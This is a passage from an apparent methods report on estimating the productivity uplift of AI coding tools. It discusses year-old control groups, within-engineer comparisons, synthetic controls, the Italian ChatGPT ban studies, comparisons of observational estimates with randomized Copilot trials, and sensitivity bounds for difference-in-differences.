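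To match a developer who first committed a Claude Code configuration file on 10 June 2025, for example, the researchers looked for people who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and never visibly adopted any of the tools in the study. From these, they picked the person with the most similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. Requiring activity on the same calendar date matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, and a comparison developer chosen at random would often be idle. The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's 11-week average, then subtracted the comparison developer's figure from the adopter's.

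The table gives the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" means the number of different repositories a developer worked on in a week.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
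| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The cumulative figures are sums of effects on different people in different years. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022, and the agent users adopted agents in 2025, when many of them probably already had autocomplete. If the agents' gains came on top of the autocomplete gain, they would compound, and the combined effect on commits would be about 230%. The figure for autonomous agents has no comparison group. Agents wrote nothing for these developers before adoption, so the researchers counted all the agents' commits as new and measured changes in the developers' own commits separately.

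#### What year-old controls solve and assume

In the example at the start of this section, non-adopters went from 20 to 26 pull requests, and hidden AI use accounted for 4 of the 6. Similar developers a year earlier, when AI was less common, might have gone from 20 to 22. Comparing adopters with that earlier group would give the correct effect of 8. Matching by calendar week also balances holidays and other seasonal patterns.

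Using developers from the previous year as controls also reduces selection bias, because once most keen developers have adopted AI, the remaining non-adopters may be people whose activity is fading. Some selection remains, since the control group still excludes anyone who visibly adopted one of the tools later.

The new assumption is that, without the tool, adopters' output would have changed as much as similar developers' output did a year earlier. If something else raised everyone's output by 3 in the later year, the controls' earlier data would not include that increase, and the estimate would be 11 instead of 8. A comparison group from the same year would remove that error but bring back the one from hidden AI use. A company could calculate both estimates, and if hidden AI use and general growth are the only important sources of error, the true effect lies between the two estimates.

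Some of the controls used AI too. The controls for the 2022 autocomplete users come from 2021, before Copilot's launch, but those for the 2025 agent users come from 2024, when many developers already used chatbots or autocomplete. The second comparison therefore estimates the effect of agents relative to ordinary practice in 2024.

#### Tests with tools that have no AI

Demirer and colleagues checked for bias by repeating the analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had no clear long-run gain in commits. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, had a lasting gain of 23%. Some of that gain may come from Docker itself, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that bias could explain. Subtracting it from the 109% gain estimated for interactive agents leaves 86%.

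The same subtraction weakens the finding on releases. Users of interactive agents made 20% more releases, but Docker users also made 12% more. The difference of about 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance. The gain in releases also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex.

In the first week after adoption, Docker users' commits rose 413%, compared with 259% for users of interactive agents. Most of this burst was gone within about five weeks. The Cursor study also dated adoption by the appearance of a configuration file, so some of its two-month gain may be a similar burst that had little to do with AI.

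As another check, the researchers compared their 36% gain in commits from autocomplete with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found in randomized trials of the same tool. But the 26% is for pull requests per week (InfoQ, 2024), and the observational data show an 11% gain on that measure. The trials' estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with either 11% or 36%.

#### Whose output rose

The percentages are averages over developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 110. The average gain for this pair is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%. This matters because less active developers gained much more. With interactive agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. When the researchers instead estimated the gain in the number of commits for each tenth of developers,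 the most active tenth gained only 11.6%. A company that applied the 109% average to its busiest engineers would probably greatly overestimate their gain.

### Weak links between code and releases

Demirer and colleagues use weak links to explain why developers who write many times as much code release only 30% more software. Software passes through stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage requires the output of the previous one and more human effort, such as review or testing. If AI speeds up only the first stage, the human effort at later stages limits the gain.

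In their model, if the output of one stage is multiplied by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of the earlier output can replace human effort. The researchers chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The low σ means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

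Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula one stage at a time gives these predictions:

| Stage | Predicted gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, because people would still have to do the rest of the work. The gain from interactive agents is larger, and the model also predicts too few files, commits and pull requests for them. Demirer and colleagues infer from this that agents also help with later stages. If so, the bottleneck will move as agents take over more review and testing, and the limit calculated from autocomplete is a poor guide to future tools.

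The pattern has other possible causes. Agents may write longer code for the same feature, which would inflate the gain in lines. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, so they may put more work into each release without releasing more often. The estimates for different stages also cover different developers, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had made some before adoption. For Claude Code, the release estimate covers 2,800 of the 17,346 developers in the commit analysis. If people who make releases are more active than average, their percentage gains would be smaller even without a bottleneck.

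App store data fit the idea that more code has not meant much more useful software, though the data have no comparison group. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same between 2024 and 2025. Either many of the new apps were poor, or users had no more attention to give to new apps.

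### The same engineer in different weeks

When nearly everyone has adopted a tool, researchers can still compare weeks when a person used it heavily with weeks when the same person did not use it. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot, such as prompts and accepted suggestions, and fitted the model

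$$\ln E[\text{PRs}_{it}] = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1\,\text{coding hours}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{browser hours}_{it} + \text{usage level}_{it}$$

The term α_i removes stable differences between engineers, and δ_t removes anything that affected everyone in week t.

| Copilot use in the week | Interactions | Share of weeks | Pull requests compared with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.5% | – |
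| Low | 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| Moderate | 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| High | 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

The 40.5% figure compares the heaviest-use weeks with weeks of no use, so it is larger than the average uplift. Even if Copilot caused every difference in the table, and engineers would have produced about the same in each kind of week without it, the average gain over all weeks would be about 23%.

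#### Do busy weeks cause AI use?

Engineers usually open more pull requests and use Copilot more in a week of coding than in a week of meetings, even if Copilot doesn't make them more productive. Heilman and colleagues therefore compare weeks with similar coding and browser time. This controls for how busy a week was, to the extent that these two measures capture it.

Controlling for coding hours also changes the estimand to output at a given number of coding hours. If Copilot makes coding more attractive and an engineer spends five more hours a week on it, the extra pull requests from those hours are not counted, so the estimate understates the effect on total output. But suppose Copilot lets an engineer finish four pull requests in 16 hours instead of 20, and the other four hours go to meetings. Total output has not changed, yet the model shows a gain because four pull requests is more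 than expected for 16 hours of coding. The researchers say their estimate is a lower bound on the total effect only if engineers do not systematically spend the saved time on other work.

The adjustment for coding time is also rough. In the model, each extra hour multiplies expected pull requests by about 1.02, so a week with 20 coding hours should have only about 1.5 times as many as a week with none. Expected pull requests therefore grow exponentially with coding hours, whereas in the researchers' plot the increase levels off. If many of the weeks without Copilot had almost no coding, the model would predict too many pull requests for them and attribute the shortfall to the lack of Copilot.

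The kind of work is harder to adjust for than the number of hours. An engineer may spend 25 hours one week tracking down an obscure bug, barely use Copilot, and submit one pull request. The next week, the same engineer may spend 25 hours on routine features that suit Copilot and submit five. Coding time is the same in both weeks, so the model would attribute the effect of the easier work to Copilot.

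Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks. Some rule out particular explanations fairly well:

- An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates, so shared deadlines are unlikely to explain much.
- The gain was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files (70% in the heaviest-use weeks), so engineers were not just splitting their work into small pieces.
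- Leaving out pull requests that changed only documentation or configuration files made the gain larger.
- Copilot use in the previous or following week did not predict more pull requests, which counts against productive spells that last for several weeks.

Two other checks are less convincing. In one, use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel and Teams had almost no relation to the number of pull requests, which the researchers take as evidence that the gain comes from help with coding. But engineers probably write fewer documents in weeks when they concentrate on code, so this result would be likely even if coding-heavy weeks explained the whole gain.

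The other check found that engineers reviewed more code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, which rules out the possibility that they had simply moved time from reviewing to writing. But Copilot in a code editor has no obvious way of producing many more reviews of colleagues' work. A simpler explanation is that engineers use Copilot more in weeks when they do more work of every kind. If so, part of the 40.5% would have happened without it.

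## Synthetic controls built from weighted comparison units

A company that gives an AI tool to one team may have no other team whose output has followed a similar path. It can instead compare the team with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several untreated units, with weights chosen to make the average match the treated unit before the treatment. Researchers use synthetic controls mainly when one large unit, such as a state, receives the treatment.

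### Choosing the weights

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out four steps:

1. Choose a donor pool, the untreated units that could go into the average.
2. Find weights that bring the donors' average as close as possible to the treated unit's output before the treatment. No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to one.
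3. Apply the same weights to the donors' later output to get the counterfactual.
4. Subtract the counterfactual from the treated unit's actual output.

Let unit 1 be the treated unit, units 2 to J + 1 the donors, and T₀ the last period before the treatment. In its simplest form, the second step solves

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to } w_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1$$

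The estimated effect in a later period t is Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ. Abadie and colleagues also match on other characteristics that help predict the outcome.

The invented figures below use one period before the tool and one after.

| Team | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.5 | 40 | 44 |
| Donor B | 0.5 | 60 | 66 |
| Donor C | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| Synthetic control | – | 50 | 55 |
| Treated team | – | 50 | 70 |

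The team produces 70 units against a counterfactual of 55, so the estimated effect is 15 units, or 27%.

A match in one period is weak evidence, because other weights fit equally well. Weights of 5/6 on A and 1/6 on C also give 50 before the tool, but they give 60 afterwards, which reduces the estimated effect to 10. Real applications fit the weights over many periods, which rules out most of these alternatives.

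Abadie and colleagues justify the method with a model of output without the treatment. Leaving out observed characteristics, it is

$$Y^N_{it} = \delta_t + \lambda_t \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here δ_t affects all units equally, λ_t is an influence that can change over time, and μ_i is how strongly unit i responds to it. For example, λ_t could be demand for mobile apps, and μ_i the share of a team's work spent on them. Difference-in-differences requires λ_t to stay constant, so that subtracting "before" from "after" removes its effect. A synthetic control allows λ_t to change, provided the donors' weighted average of μ equals the treated team's μ.

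We can't observe μ directly, but a synthetic team with too little mobile work would fall behind the real one whenever demand for apps rose, so a close match through several rises and falls suggests that the two teams have similar values of μ. Abadie and colleagues prove that if the match is good, the possible bias shrinks as the number of earlier periods grows. The possible bias is larger when the data are noisier or the donor pool is bigger.

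### California's tobacco law

Abadie and colleagues applied the method to Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the United States was a poor comparison because its cigarette sales per person were 27% higher than California's by 1988, and the two trends had been diverging since the late 1970s. A weighted average of Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%) closely matched California's sales from 1970 to 1988. Over the next twelve years, Californians bought almost 20 fewer packs per person each year than this weighted average, a difference of about 25%.

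Anyone who knows the states can judge whether this mixture makes sense. A manager could likewise judge a synthetic team made of, say, 60% payments team and 40% search team.

Some units have no good match. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any donor state in every year before the law, so no average of those states could reach its level. A company's most productive team would have the same problem. Abadie and colleagues advise against using a synthetic control when the fit is poor.

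### Overfitting, placebo tests and leave-one-out checks

A close fit can also be misleading if the history is short. Suppose a team that normally produces 50 units has a lucky month and produces 56, while two donors steadily produce 50 and 60. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the donors match the lucky month exactly. The next month, the team adopts a tool that has no effect, and its output returns to 50. The synthetic control stays at 56, so the tool appears to have reduced output by 6 units.

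Over a long history, lucky and unlucky months mostly cancel out. But with six months of data and 19 donors, some set of weights may fit the noise closely. Switching to weekly totals adds little because they cover the same six months of changes in demand. A better check is to fit the weights on the first part of the pre-tool history and see whether the synthetic control still matches the team in the rest of it.

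Placebo tests show how large a gap can arise without any treatment. Researchers pretend that each donor in turn received the treatment, build a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and record the gap after the treatment date. With 19 donors, they get 20 gaps including the real one. If the real gap is the largest, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest possible with 19 donors. A company with only five untreated teams can't get a p-value below 1/6.

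Donors with a poor fit often show large gaps both before and after the treatment date, so Abadie and colleagues divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

As with staggered starts, this is an exact test only if chance decided who got the treatment.

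Leave-one-out checks show how much the result depends on a single donor. In the example, leaving out C changes nothing because its weight is zero. Leaving out B moves the weights to A and C, and the effect falls from 15 to 10. Without A, no match is possible because B and C both produced more than 50 before the tool. So the estimate of 15 depends heavily on A and B, and would be wrong if, for example, B had just lost two engineers.

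### What the newer versions repair

The augmented synthetic control corrects for an imperfect match between the synthetic control and the treated unit. *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein, 2018) uses a second model to estimate the bias that the mismatch causes. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) describes applying this model to both the synthetic control and the treated unit, then subtracting the difference between the two predictions (synthetic minus treated) from the original counterfactual.

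Suppose the treated team had produced 70 units before the tool, and only A and B were available as donors. The closest match is B alone, which produced 60 units before and 66 after, so the original counterfactual is 66. Both donors grew by 10%, so a simple model predicts 66 for B and 77 for the treated team. The correction adds the difference of 11 to the original counterfactual, which raises it to 77.

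The correction is equivalent to giving A a weight of −0.5 and B a weight of 1.5. It assumes the donors' growth rate also holds for a team outside their range. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main version uses ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients and so makes the correction smaller. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) describes this as "limited extrapolation".

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that doesn't require the synthetic control to match the treated unit's level. For example, a team that produces 110 units can be compared with a synthetic control that produces 60, as long as their output moved in parallel before the team adopted the AI tool. Ordinary difference-in-differences also allows different levels, but it gives every donor the same weight, even if some followed a different trend.

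The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the donors' later output. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), which uses the method for a second estimate of GitHub Copilot's effect, notes that periods close to the treatment get more weight than distant ones. A penalty on concentrated weights spreads the weight over more donors, so the estimate depends less on any one donor.

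The generalized synthetic control, which Yiqing Xu proposed in 2017, handles many treated units whose treatment starts at different times. It first estimates the shared influences (δ_t and λ_t) from the donors. It then uses each treated unit's history to estimate how strongly that unit responds to them, and projects the unit's output forward. To decide how many separate λ influences to include, the software hides some of the data and checks which number predicts it best. If that number is zero, the model contains only a usual level for each unit and a common effect for each month, so the estimate relies on parallel trends, as difference-in-differences does.

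### Copilot in open-source projects

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) is the largest synthetic control study of an AI coding tool. It applied the generalized synthetic control method to 7,637 public GitHub projects from January 2021 to December 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. GitHub provided the monthly share of each project's contributors who used Copilot. The 4,491 treated projects had contributors who used it, while the 3,146 donor projects had none and relied on code editors that Copilot did not support.

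After the first use of Copilot, the number of pull requests eventually merged rose by 5.9%. The number of developers with merged work rose by 3.4%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 2.1%. Pull requests also took 8% longer to merge on average and received 6.5% more comments each. Even so, the number merged within three days rose by 4.1%.

The software set the number of λ influences to zero, which shows only that adding them did not improve the predictions. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that project and month effects "effectively accounted for" hidden changes over time, but a change that began in the treated projects at the same time as Copilot use could still bias the result.

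Such a change is likely because of how they dated the treatment. A project counts as treated from the first month in which any contributor used Copilot, and a month with more contributors is more likely to include a user. If one developer in ten used Copilot, a month with three contributors would have a 27% chance of including a user, and a month with ten would have a 65% chance. Growing projects would therefore tend to enter the treated group earlier, and some of their growth would look like an effect of Copilot.

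To check for selection, Song and colleagues matched similar projects, compared projects that used the same supported editor, and predicted Copilot use from its adoption by contributors' past collaborators on other projects. They also removed the overlap in developers between treated and donor projects to limit spillover. All these checks gave similar results, which makes a pure selection effect less likely. But growing projects may also attract contributors whose collaborators adopt new tools early.

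The 5.9% increase is for a project where some contributors used Copilot, so it is probably smaller than the increase in each user's own output. If Copilot users did a fifth of a project's work and nobody else's output changed, the users' output would have to rise by about 30% to raise the project's output by 5.9%.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 would have suited a synthetic control, since it affected one country with many similar neighbours. But in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used generalized synthetic control only to study how people got around the ban, with other EU countries as donors. They estimate that on the first working day, the ban raised Italy's score for searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale.

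For coding output, they used difference-in-differences. Developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely to publish a release on a given day for two working days, and then recovered. Their total activity on GitHub did not clearly change, and neither did the output of developers without a listed organization. Part of the fall may have come from time spent finding ways around the ban rather than from the loss of ChatGPT.

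The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covers more than 36,000 users and compares Monday to Thursday in the two weeks, which avoids Good Friday. Developers who joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23%. Leaving out each comparison country in turn did not change the findings.

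*Beyond Code*, a 2025 successor, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about inexperienced developers. It also uses difference-in-differences, but compares Italy with France and Portugal over 16 weeks and covers 88,022 users before matching. The combined number of new projects, commits and pull requests fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

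The longer period doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because *Beyond Code* reports similar results using only the first week of the ban. The two studies also differ in their comparison countries, their measures of output and their definitions of an inexperienced developer, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Even the direction of the effect on inexperienced developers is therefore uncertain.

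Both studies probably overstate their precision. They calculate standard errors as if thousands of Italian developers provided separate evidence, but anything else that affected Italy that month would have affected many of them together. A placebo test by country would account for this. Its smallest possible p-value would be 1/3 with only France and Portugal as donors, or 1/27 with the other 26 EU countries.

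### Where clean donors can still come from

Donors must be untreated, which becomes harder to ensure as the treatment spreads. Abadie and colleagues excluded eleven states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises, along with the District of Columbia. They ended their study in 2000 because many other states were adopting similar measures by then.

In the example with the treated team, suppose all the growth of donors A and B came from AI use that nobody recorded. Without AI they would have stayed at 40 and 60, so the counterfactual would be 50 and the tool's effect would be 20 instead of 15. AI use by donor C would not matter, because its weight is zero. But the donors that best match a team of AI adopters are often the most likely to adopt AI themselves, so excluding them to keep AI use out of the pool makes the match worse.

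#### Regions with late access

*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares GitHub activity per 100,000 people in 120 countries where ChatGPT was available at launch with activity in 27 where it wasn't. The table gives the paper's estimates as percentages of the baseline averages, with asterisks for those that differ significantly from zero.

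| Outcome | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | +121%* | +80% | +87%* |
| Projects | +151%* | +42% | +19% |
| Developer accounts | +110%* | +3% | +10% |

A chatbot is unlikely to have doubled the number of developers so soon after its launch. More probably, the countries with access were already growing faster, and weighting the donors removed much of this difference. The remaining estimate of an 80% to 87% rise in uploads is hard to believe, so the weighted donors were probably not a good match either.

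ChatGPT was unavailable in countries including China, Iran and Russia, where sanctions, war or internet controls may also have affected GitHub activity. If these held back growth in the donor countries after ChatGPT launched, the estimated effect of AI would be too large. People in these countries can also use a VPN or another company's model, which would make the estimate too small.

#### Projects that restrict AI

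Some open-source projects refuse AI-written code, and some companies keep AI away from sensitive systems. Their records might provide donors from the same months as the treated team. But people there may still use AI in secret. Developers who like AI may also leave for projects that allow it, which would lower the donors' output and make the measured uplift too large.

The reason for the restriction matters too. A project that banned AI after receiving many poor AI-written contributions has already been affected by AI. A defence contractor that has always kept its code on isolated computers is a cleaner donor, but its output depends on government contracts, and it may not respond to industry-wide changes as other software companies do.

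Song and colleagues' donor projects would be of little use today. In 2022, a project couldn't use Copilot if its editor didn't support it, but many current agents run outside the editor.

#### Periods before AI

Old records contain little or no AI use but, like Demirer and colleagues' year-old controls, they don't reflect other changes since then. This is a particular problem for a synthetic control, which relies on the donors and the treated unit experiencing the same outside influences at the same time. Donors from 2019 may match a team's recent growth only by coincidence, so the estimate could be too large or too small.

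Fitting the weights also requires a recent history without AI, which few treated teams have. A company can instead compare a new model with last year's, as in a multiple-baseline design. The donors are then teams that keep the old model. An AI laboratory that gives the new model to everyone would have to look for donors among rival laboratories, which use AI too.

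## How observational estimates compare with randomized trials

Researchers can test an observational method against a randomized trial. In a within-study comparison, they estimate the same effect twice, once from the trial and once by comparing the treated people with a group that was not randomly assigned. If the trial is sound and both estimates cover the same people and outcome, the difference between them is the observational method's bias plus noise. Few such comparisons exist for AI tools, so much of the evidence about these methods comes from studies of job training and advertising.

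### Job training, health insurance and advertising

The economist Robert LaLonde made this kind of test famous in 1986, using a US job training programme for people with very poor job prospects. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the study and reanalyses its data. In the trial, training raised later yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and re-estimated the effect with the usual methods of the time, including difference-in-differences. The new estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Men in one survey had earned about $14,000 in 1975 and men in the other about $19,000, compared with $3,000 for men in the trial, so their earnings were a poor guide to what the trainees would have earned without training.

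In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's result for a subgroup of the men by using only survey respondents with similar backgrounds and earlier earnings. Imbens and Xu tried ten methods on the same subgroup. After they removed people with no close match, the estimates from one survey centred on the trial's figure of $1,911. With the other survey, the trial's figure was $306, and all the estimates were negative but too imprecise to rule out that figure.

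Imbens and Xu then used the same methods to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect is zero, but every method estimated a large negative effect. The close match with the first survey was probably luck. Without a trial, researchers would have had only the check on earlier earnings as a reason to distrust the estimates from that survey.

Interrupted time series have a mixed record. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) uses data from an experiment in which Oregon offered public health insurance by lottery. It shows that a time series without a comparison group can give misleading results and is more vulnerable to confounding than researchers often admit. One reason is that reforms often follow a widely publicized incident, so several happen at about the same time (*Standards of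 Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science*). The Google method, which uses comparison series, came close to the trial's result in its advertising test. Two tests are too few to show how often either version works, but they support using a comparison series whenever one exists.

The largest test, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), analysed 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook. For the observational estimates, it ignored the control groups and compared people who saw an ad with people who were eligible to see it but didn't. It adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including recent purchases, either by matching similar users or by a machine learning method. The table gives each method's median estimate of the increase caused by the ads.

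| Outcome | Trial | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding an item to a basket, or similar | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the trial's result than a plain comparison of the two groups did. Machine learning removed at least half of the selection bias in somewhat more than half of cases, but its estimate still differed significantly from the trial's in about three quarters of cases. Even in the 10% of experiments with the largest effects on page views, the machine learning estimate was typically off by 168% of the true effect.

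Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs an auction each time a page loads to decide who sees an ad, and it doesn't keep all the information that goes into the decision. Deployment logs similarly record when a developer opened an AI tool but not why.

### GitHub Copilot at three companies

The closest test for AI coding tools comes from trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) reports both an experimental and a difference-in-differences estimate of how much Copilot raised the same developers' weekly pull requests. Copilot offered only autocomplete during the trials in 2022 and 2023, so the comparison is better evidence about methods than about current tools.

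The experimental estimate compares developers who were randomly offered Copilot with a control group. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who received the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests. But many of them didn't use Copilot, and the offer raised its use by only about 18 percentage points on average. Dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives an effect of about 22% on the developers who adopted Copilot because of the offer. The division also raises the standard error from about 4 percentage points to 22. For their main estimate, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, which makes the estimate more precise.

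The difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in each adopter's output with the change among developers who hadn't adopted Copilot or whose status didn't change, regardless of who received the offer. The table gives both estimates as percentages of average weekly pull requests before the trial, with standard errors in brackets.

| Company | Difference-in-differences | Experimental estimate |
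|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.63 (2.49) | 27.38 (12.88) |
| Accenture | 52.65 (9.46) | 17.94 (18.72) |
| Anonymous company | 1.70 (2.47) | 54.03 (42.63) |
| Combined | 6.24 (1.72) | 26.08 (10.3) |

The supplement by Cui and colleagues separates the first three months after adoption from later use. The difference-in-differences estimates are 2.16% (standard error 2.45) for early use and 10.55% (3.35) for later use. The experimental estimates are 32.39% (18.39) for early use and 31.51% (22.17) for later use. The units are the same as in the table above. The supplement doesn't identify the companies these figures cover.

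#### How much of the gap could be noise?

Noise alone could produce most of these gaps. If the two combined estimates were independent, their difference of 20 points would have a standard error of about 10.4. A gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time even if both methods were unbiased and measured the same effect. The corresponding probability is about 10% for early use and 35% for later use. These calculations are approximate because both estimates use the same developers. No single company's gap is clearly too large to be noise.

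The combined gap is also misleading because the two averages weight the companies differently. Each gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Accenture counts for 3% of the difference-in-differences average but 30% of the experimental one, while the anonymous company counts for 49% of the first and 6% of the second. With the experimental weights, the difference-in-differences average would rise from 6% to 21%, close to the trials' 26%. But this agreement would come from a low estimate at Microsoft and a high one at Accenture cancelling out.

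The trials are an uncertain benchmark too. The 95% interval for the combined experimental estimate runs from about 6% to 46%. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of its participants, and the remaining data gave an estimate of −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

#### What else could cause it

The two methods measure effects on different people. The experimental estimate covers developers who adopted Copilot because their company offered it, mostly in the weeks when the offer made the most difference. The difference-in-differences estimate covers everyone who adopted it, including control group members who got access later. If the people who responded to Microsoft's emails were those who stood to gain most, both estimates for Microsoft could be correct.

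Difference-in-differences estimates could also be biased. Cui and colleagues used a two-way fixed effects model, which underestimates the effect when early adopters keep improving and serve as a comparison for later ones. The supplement's estimates do grow with time since adoption. Developers may also have tried Copilot when they were about to write less code, for example because they had moved to unfamiliar work.

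At Accenture, the error may have been in the other direction. Its developers work on client projects, and a developer starting a coding project after a quiet period might install Copilot and begin submitting pull requests in the same week. The developers averaged 0.13 pull requests a week before the trial, so a 53% increase is one more every 15 weeks. A version of the model designed for counts lowers the estimate from 53% to 23%. An estimate that changes this much with the choice of model is weak evidence of uplift, even though its standard error is small.

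A company can't correct its own difference-in-differences estimate by multiplying it by four, the ratio of the two combined estimates, because in these data the size of the gap is uncertain and its direction varies between companies.

### Logs and self-reports

Surveys generally give larger gains than logs do. In METR's survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, the median reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times in value and 3 times in speed. In logs from the same period, Microsoft's adopters of command-line agents merged 24% more pull requests than projected. But the Microsoft figure is the gain from adding agents to an existing AI assistant, while the survey compared AI with no AI, so the results should differ even if both are accurate.

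METR notes that surveys have tended to report larger gains than field experiments, but that most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys later. Some of the difference may therefore come from AI tools having improved. To measure the error in self-reports, researchers need both self-reports and experimental data on the same outcome for the same people. METR knows of only one such study, its own trial of early 2025, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points.

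There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, similar to the gain developers in that trial believed they were getting while AI was in fact slowing them down. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

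METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because its staff know about the earlier overestimates and correct for them. But the staff may correct too much, do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How large a violation would overturn the result?

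Without a trial, researchers can calculate how wrong their assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do this for difference-in-differences. Let β_t be the gap between adopters and non-adopters in month t, compared with the gap just before adoption. It has two parts:

$$\beta_t = \tau_t + \delta_t$$

τ_t is the tool's effect, and δ_t is the gap that would have opened without the tool. Parallel trends means that δ_t is zero after adoption. Rambachan and Roth allow it to differ from zero, but assume that it can't change much more from month to month after adoption than it did before. If month 0 is the last month before adoption, then for every later month

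$$|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \le \bar M \times \text{the largest monthly change in } \delta \text{ before adoption}$$

The analyst chooses M̄. A value of 1 means the trends diverge no faster after adoption than in the worst month before it, and a value of 2 allows them to diverge up to twice as fast.

Suppose the estimate is 12% in the first month after adoption, and the largest change before adoption was 3 points. With M̄ = 2, the bias could be up to twice that, or 6 points, in either direction, so the true effect is between 6% and 18%, before allowing for sampling error. The range excludes zero until M̄ reaches 4, so for smaller values we can still conclude that the tool helped. The possible bias accumulates over time, so if the estimate is still 12% in the second month, M̄ = 2 gives a range from zero to 24%.

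Noisy data make an ordinary pre-trend test easier to pass. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that Rambachan and Roth's intervals instead tend to widen when sampling error makes the earlier trends uncertain. Their software package, HonestDiD, calculates these intervals.

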